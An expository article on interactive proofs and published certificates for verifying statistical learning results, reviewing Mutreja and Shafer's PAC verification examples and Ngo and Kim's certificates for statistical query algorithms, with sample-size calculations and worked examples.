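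The problem comes from testing the 40 queries together. If A asks them one at a time, each batch has only two regions, and there are 40 times as many batches. The verifier then needs only on the order of log(40bk/δ)/τ² examples. So an algorithm with a large partition size may still be verifiable, but the region table is unsuitable for a short list of overlapping queries.

The table saves data only when a batch contains an enormous number of queries. Checking the answers to n queries directly takes on the order of log(n)/τ² examples, while testing a table of s regions takes on the order of √s/τ². Ignoring constants, the table is better only if n exceeds e^√s. For 10,000 regions, that is about 3 × 10⁴³ queries, so A couldn't list them individually and would have to describe them all at once, for instance as every event its regions can form.

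Mutreja and Shafer compare the two methods for T batches of this kind, each with d regions and 2^d queries. Checking all the answers directly takes on the order of (d + log T)/τ² examples, while testing the tables takes on the order of √d·log(T)/τ². For d = 10,000 and T = 100, ignoring constants, testing the tables takes about 1/22 as many examples.

Finding the regions can also be hard. The journal version adds the condition that an efficient algorithm exists for this step. Some simple kinds of query don't meet this condition unless P = NP. For example, if each query tests whether at least one of three bits has a given value, deciding whether a region is empty can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution.

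### Portfolios and distributions

The portfolio example from Mutreja and Shafer's paper needs the probabilities of a huge number of events at once. An agent chooses n of 2n items. One item then comes up at random, and the agent loses if it didn't choose that item. For instance, a shop with room for 1,000 of 2,000 products loses a sale if the next customer wants one it doesn't stock. The data are past purchases, with no labels.

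The algorithm queries the probability of every set of items in a single batch, then chooses the set of n items with the highest probability. The regions are the 2n individual items, so the prover sends a table of their probabilities. The verifier tests the table and chooses the n most probable items. If the table is within ε/2 of the true distribution, the loss of this choice is at most ε above the minimum. The verifier doesn't need repeated runs, because the table alone determines the choice.

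The possible choices have VC dimension n, so estimating the loss of every choice without a prover takes on the order of n/ε² purchases. For the shop at ε = 10%, that is 100,000 purchases, ignoring constants and logarithms. The verifier tests the table at distance 5%, which takes about 18,000 purchases.

Mutreja and Shafer use their √d lower bound to show that the verifier needs at least order √n purchases. The proof of that bound compares random labels with slightly biased ones. This problem has no labels, but the proof is easy to adapt by arranging the products in n pairs and comparing the case where all products are equally popular with the case where one product in each pair is slightly more popular.

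In distribution learning, the output is a description of the whole distribution, and its loss is its total variation distance from the true distribution. This task fits the new definition because an identity tester can check such a description, but it doesn't fit the protocol's last step. Although the verifier can measure a classifier's loss by counting its mistakes on a test set, it can't measure total variation distance this way, because each outcome's contribution depends on its true probability, which the verifier doesn't know.

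### Graphs

Mutreja and Shafer also apply distribution learning to graphs. The unknown graph has n vertices, each with a bounded number of edges, and every data point is a random edge. The prover sends a list of all the edges. The verifier uses on the order of √n/ε² samples to ensure that only a small fraction of the list is wrong. It then solves a problem on the listed graph.

The 2023 version claims that this works for finding a maximum matching, the largest possible set of edges that share no vertices. The loss is the number of edges by which the output differs from the nearest maximum matching, divided by n. But a few wrong edges in the graph can change the entire solution. In a path of 1,000 edges, numbered in order, if the first edge is missing, the only maximum matching consists of the even-numbered edges. If the last edge is missing instead, it consists of the odd-numbered edges,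 so the two matchings have no edge in common.

A prover can describe one of these graphs when the other is the true one. The verifier can detect this only if it draws the one true edge missing from the prover's list, which takes about 1,000 samples on average. For this loss, verification therefore takes on the order of n samples even with a prover, so the claimed √n is wrong.

The same problem affects the paper's other example, colouring the vertices with as few colours as possible so that neighbours differ. If two long paths are joined by a single edge, moving that edge to the neighbouring vertex on one path means every colour on that path has to switch relative to the other path, so the verifier again has to find one particular edge.

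The journal version replaces both examples with vertex cover, the task of choosing vertices so that every edge has at least one end among them. The benchmark is a greedy algorithm that goes through the edges in a fixed order and adds both ends of an edge whenever neither is in the cover yet. Its cover is at most twice the smallest possible size. The loss is the share of vertices in the cover, or 1 if the cover misses more than 1% of the edges.

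This loss is much less sensitive to errors in the list. Mutreja and Shafer prove that if the listed graph differs from the true one by j edges, the size of the greedy cover changes by at most 2j. The cover may contain different vertices, but the loss depends only on how many there are. A verifier that runs the greedy algorithm on a nearly correct list therefore gets a cover that is about the right size and misses few edges.

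The example also shows why it helps to compare the output with that of a particular algorithm. Suppose the graph consists of many separate three-edge paths, and the middle edge of each path comes first in the order. The greedy algorithm chooses the two middle vertices of each path, which gives the smallest possible cover and contains half of all vertices. A guarantee of at most twice the smallest size would allow a cover containing every vertex, while the verifier's guarantee is close to half of the vertices.

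This saves data only if the graph is very large. To keep the missed edges below 1%, ε can be at most about 1%. Ignoring constants, √n/ε² is then smaller than n only if the graph has more than 100 million vertices.

A promise about the graph can remove the dependence on n, as in the earlier example of a perfect matching. The problem with the long path doesn't arise there, because the matching is the whole graph. The journal version gives a similar example for vertex cover, in which the verifier knows the size of the smallest cover. The prover proposes a set of that size, and the verifier rejects it if it misses any sampled edge. At ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 300 edges are enough for a graph of any size, while finding such a cover without help takes order n edges. As in the realizable case, the verifier knows in advance how good the best solution is, so it only has to test the proposed one.

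Changing what the prover has to show can have the same effect. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) describes verifiers that need only a constant number of samples. Its main example is showing that two distributions are far apart, rather than close, as is usual. The verifier can pick one of the two distributions by coin toss, draw a sample from it and ask the prover which one it came from. A prover that knows both distributions can be right 75% of the time if they are at distance 1/2, but no prover can do better than 50% if they are identical. The verifier can tell these two cases apart after a few dozen rounds, however many outcomes there are.

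## Can one certificate for a statistical algorithm convince everyone?

In the interactive protocol for statistical query algorithms, the verifier runs the algorithm and sends the algorithm's queries to the prover in batches. Only that verifier has reason to trust the result. A second buyer can't rely on a record of the exchange, because the first verifier may have colluded with the seller, for instance by picking random bits that made a bad model look good. Even an honest verifier checked the model against its own data, which may differ from the second buyer's. The seller would have to repeat the protocol with every buyer while both are online.

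Ngo and Kim replace the exchange with a certificate that the prover publishes once, together with the hypothesis. Any reader can check it against her own small sample.

### What the definition requires

Ngo and Kim define verification for a prover and a verifier who both learn about the data through statistical queries. The honest prover's answers are accurate to within a tolerance τ_P, and the verifier's to within τ_V. For each distribution D, G(D) is the set of acceptable hypotheses, such as all the ε-good ones. Completeness and soundness work as in PAC verification, except that an accepted hypothesis must belong to G(D). Each may fail with probability at most γ.

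A certificate is a protocol with a single message, from the prover to the reader. As before, completeness applies only if both have data from the same distribution. Soundness applies to the reader's distribution, whatever data the prover used. Ngo and Kim call this universal soundness, and it follows from ordinary soundness, which covers every prover, including an honest one with data from a different distribution.

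### Publishing the answers

The simplest construction is for a deterministic algorithm A that reaches its goal whenever all its queries get answers accurate to within τ.

1. The prover runs A, answers each query to within τ/3, and publishes the hypothesis with the list of answers.
2. The reader runs A herself and gives it the published answers in order. Because A is deterministic, this reproduces the prover's queries, so the list doesn't have to include them. She rejects if A doesn't output the published hypothesis.
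3. She estimates the answers to all these queries from her own sample, each to within τ/3. She rejects if any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3.

If the data come from the same distribution, an honest prover's answers and the reader's estimates are all within τ/3 of the truth, so she accepts. For soundness, if she accepts a certificate from anyone, every published answer is within 2τ/3 + τ/3 = τ of the true probability in her population. She has therefore run A with valid answers, so its output meets the goal.

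In an invented example, a laboratory wants a cut-off for a blood marker that roughly 10% of patients exceed. The algorithm starts in the middle of the range from 0 to 100 and queries the share of patients above that point. It moves up if the answer is over 14%, moves down if it is under 6%, and otherwise stops. With τ at 3 percentage points, between 3% and 17% of patients exceed the final cut-off. Two hospitals check the laboratory's certificate.

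| Share of patients above | Published answer | Hospital A's estimate | Hospital B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 33% | 25% |
| 75 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 62.5 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| 68.75 | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The estimates may differ from the published answers by at most 2 points. Hospital A accepts the cut-off of 68.75. Hospital B rejects it because its estimate for the first query differs by more than that, although the cut-off suits its patients just as well.

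Hospital B could avoid this mistake with a small addition to Ngo and Kim's check, rerunning the algorithm with its own estimates. The rerun is valid for B's own patients and leads to the same four queries and the same cut-off, so B can accept. This wouldn't help much with gradient descent, where a slightly different answer changes every later query.

Ngo and Kim leave to future work a completeness guarantee for readers whose populations are only similar to the prover's. A prover can allow for some differences by answering more accurately than the protocol requires. If its answers are accurate to within τ/6, it can convince any reader whose population's true answers differ from those of the prover's population by at most τ/6, but it needs about four times as much data.

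In this example, the hospitals could have tested the final cut-off with a single query. A certificate is more useful when the reader can't test the goal directly, for instance when the hypothesis has to be nearly the best in a class.

### What each side pays

The reader knows all the queries before she looks at her data, so by Hoeffding's inequality she needs on the order of log(k/δ)/τ² examples for k queries. With τ = δ = 5%, that is about 23,200 examples for 10,000 queries and about 31,500 for a million.

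The prover needs more examples because A chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, and reusing one sample for such queries can give badly wrong results. The best methods need on the order of √k/τ² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the constant factor is taken to be 1, that is about 2.2 million examples for the 10,000 queries. Steinke and Ullman proved in 2015 that growth with √k is unavoidable in general, at least when the set of possible data points is large enough. But if all the queries that A could ever ask form a class of VC dimension d, uniform convergence guarantees that on the order of d/τ² examples are enough to answer them all. The number of examples the prover needs then stops growing once √k reaches about d.

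The certificate is short. At 10 bits per answer, 10,000 answers take up 12.5 kilobytes. But the reader saves no computing time, because she has to run A in full.

The verifier's sample must be one that the prover knew nothing about when it wrote the certificate. Ngo and Kim's definition lets a cheating prover know the verifier's query answers, which is harmless if those answers are always within the tolerance. But if the answers come from a sample, a prover who knows the sample can steer A towards queries on which the sample is misleading. Readers therefore can't all use the same public test set.

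The failure probability also applies to each reader separately. If 1,000 readers check a false certificate at δ = 5%, about 50 of them may accept it. To keep the chance that anyone accepts it below 5%, each reader can lower δ to 0.005%, which raises the number of examples from 23,200 to about 35,700.

A reader who announces her verdict may reveal something about the people in her sample. Ngo and Kim give a differentially private version of the check, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any outcome. The reader looks only at the largest difference between her estimates and the published answers, and adds randomness to how she selects it. This adds on the order of log(k/δ)/(τρ) examples, where ρ is the privacy parameter and smaller values give more protection. Ignoring constants, this exceeds what the check already needs only if ρ is below τ.

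### Algorithms that make random choices

If A uses random bits and the prover chooses them, the prover could try many choices until A fails, then publish that run. Ngo and Kim prevent this with the Fiat-Shamir method from cryptography. The prover must compute the random bits by applying a public hash function to its messages so far, and the reader repeats the computation.

The proof treats the hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can evaluate, an assumption known as the random oracle model. Real hash functions aren't perfectly random, and some protocols are secure in this model but not in practice. Cryptographers still generally regard such a proof as strong evidence of security. Unlike the proof for deterministic algorithms, this proof covers only provers that can evaluate the hash function at most t times.

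A cheating prover can change its messages and hash again until it gets bits that suit it. How much this helps depends on the number of epochs, ℓ. An epoch starts with fresh random bits and then continues deterministically. If A fails with probability γ, the certificate fails with probability at most

C(t + ℓ, ℓ) · γ,

where C(t + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from t + ℓ. With one epoch and t = 2⁶⁰, the factor is about 2⁶⁰. If γ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the certificate still fails with probability at most about one in a trillion. With ten epochs the factor is about 2⁵⁷⁸.

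The method therefore suits an algorithm that picks a random starting point and then runs deterministically, but not one that makes new random choices at each of thousands of steps. A one-epoch algorithm that fails a third of the time can reduce its failure probability to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by drawing the random bits for 64 runs at once and keeping the hypothesis with the lowest estimated loss, if the goal allows for the small error in those estimates.

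The algorithm must also work with public state, meaning that whoever answers its queries may know all the random bits drawn so far. Suppose A draws 100 random signs, asks for 100 probabilities, multiplies each answer by its sign and takes the average. Each answer can be off by up to τ, here 1 percentage point. If the signs are secret, the errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by no more than about 0.1 points. A prover who knows the signs can make every error push the average in the same direction, leaving it off by a full point. A could draw the signs after receiving the answers, but that adds an epoch.

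### Keeping the random bits secret

Ngo and Kim also describe an interactive variant for algorithms that need secrecy. The verifier runs A with secret random bits and sends each query to the prover, which answers immediately. After A finishes, the verifier checks all the answers together against its own sample, using on the order of log(k/δ)/τ² examples. Mutreja and Shafer independently include the same kind of check in their journal version.

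This variant works for any number of epochs and needs no hash function or limit on the prover's computing power. But it convinces only the verifier who took part, so the prover has to answer all the queries again for each new verifier.

The same method works for interactive protocols in which the verifier makes its own statistical queries. The original protocol must be sound with public state, and its queries must be public, meaning the verifier tells the prover every query it makes. The prover then answers those queries too, and the verifier checks the answers in one batch at the end.

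### How many queries a verifier has to ask

The efficiency of this final check leads to a lower bound on the number of queries. Take any protocol of this kind that PAC verifies a class of VC dimension d, and suppose its verifier asks k queries with tolerance τ. With the final check, the verifier can run on the order of log(k)/τ² examples. But Mutreja and Shafer proved that every PAC verifier needs at least order √d/ε² examples. Therefore

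log k ≥ c · √d · (τ/ε)²

for some constant c above zero. If τ is at least a fixed fraction of ε, then k must grow at least exponentially in √d. Each query takes at least one step, so the verifier's running time can't be polynomial in d, even with an all-powerful prover.

The bound weakens as τ shrinks and gives no information once τ is around ε/d^(1/4), which is a tenth of ε for d = 10,000. With much finer tolerances, a small number of queries can be enough. For unions of d intervals, the prover can divide the line into cells, and the verifier can ask for the share of examples with each label in each cell. This takes about 24d/ε queries with a tolerance of ε²/(72d). But answering them that accurately takes more than order d²/ε⁴ examples, so the verifier would need fewer examples to learn the class on its own.

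The bound also doesn't apply to verifiers that work directly with examples. Mutreja and Shafer's verifier for unions of intervals runs in polynomial time because its identity tester can look for pairs of examples in the same cell. A statistical query can't do this because it concerns only one example at a time.

The proven bound is weak at realistic sizes. With τ = ε and the constants from the two proofs, it requires no more than a few thousand queries at d = 100 million, but more than 10⁴⁶ at d = 10 billion.

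### Certificates compared with interactive protocols

The table compares these methods with the earlier interactive protocol, in which the prover sends a table of probabilities for the s regions that a batch of queries distinguishes. The example counts omit constants and the dependence on δ. For region tables, they also omit further logarithmic factors and the examples used in the final comparison of hypotheses.

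| Method | Who can check | Verifier's examples | Algorithms | Cheating provers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with region tables | The verifier who takes part | √s/τ² | Those with few regions per batch | All |
| Interactive, with one final check | The verifier who takes part | log(k)/τ² | All statistical query algorithms | All |
| Certificate without random bits | Any reader, at any time | log(k)/τ² | Deterministic | All |
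| Certificate with hashed random bits | Any reader, at any time | log(k)/τ² | Few epochs, and correct with public state | Those with limited hashing |

Except with enormous batches of queries, log(k) is far smaller than √s. The guarantees also differ for algorithms that usually work well but sometimes don't. Mutreja and Shafer's protocol limits the loss to A's average plus ε. An accepted certificate guarantees only that the hypothesis meets a goal that A reaches in every valid run or, if A is randomised, in nearly every one. For the earlier algorithm that has a loss of 10% or 30% with equal probability, the region-table protocol guarantees a loss of at most 25%. A certificate guarantees only a loss of at most 30%, because a cheating prover can keep hashing until it gets a bad run.

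Region tables could apparently go into a certificate too, although neither paper does this. For a deterministic algorithm, the prover would publish one table for each batch, and each reader would test all the tables on her own sample. An honest prover would still need a large amount of data to make the tables accurate, but it would collect that data only once for all readers.
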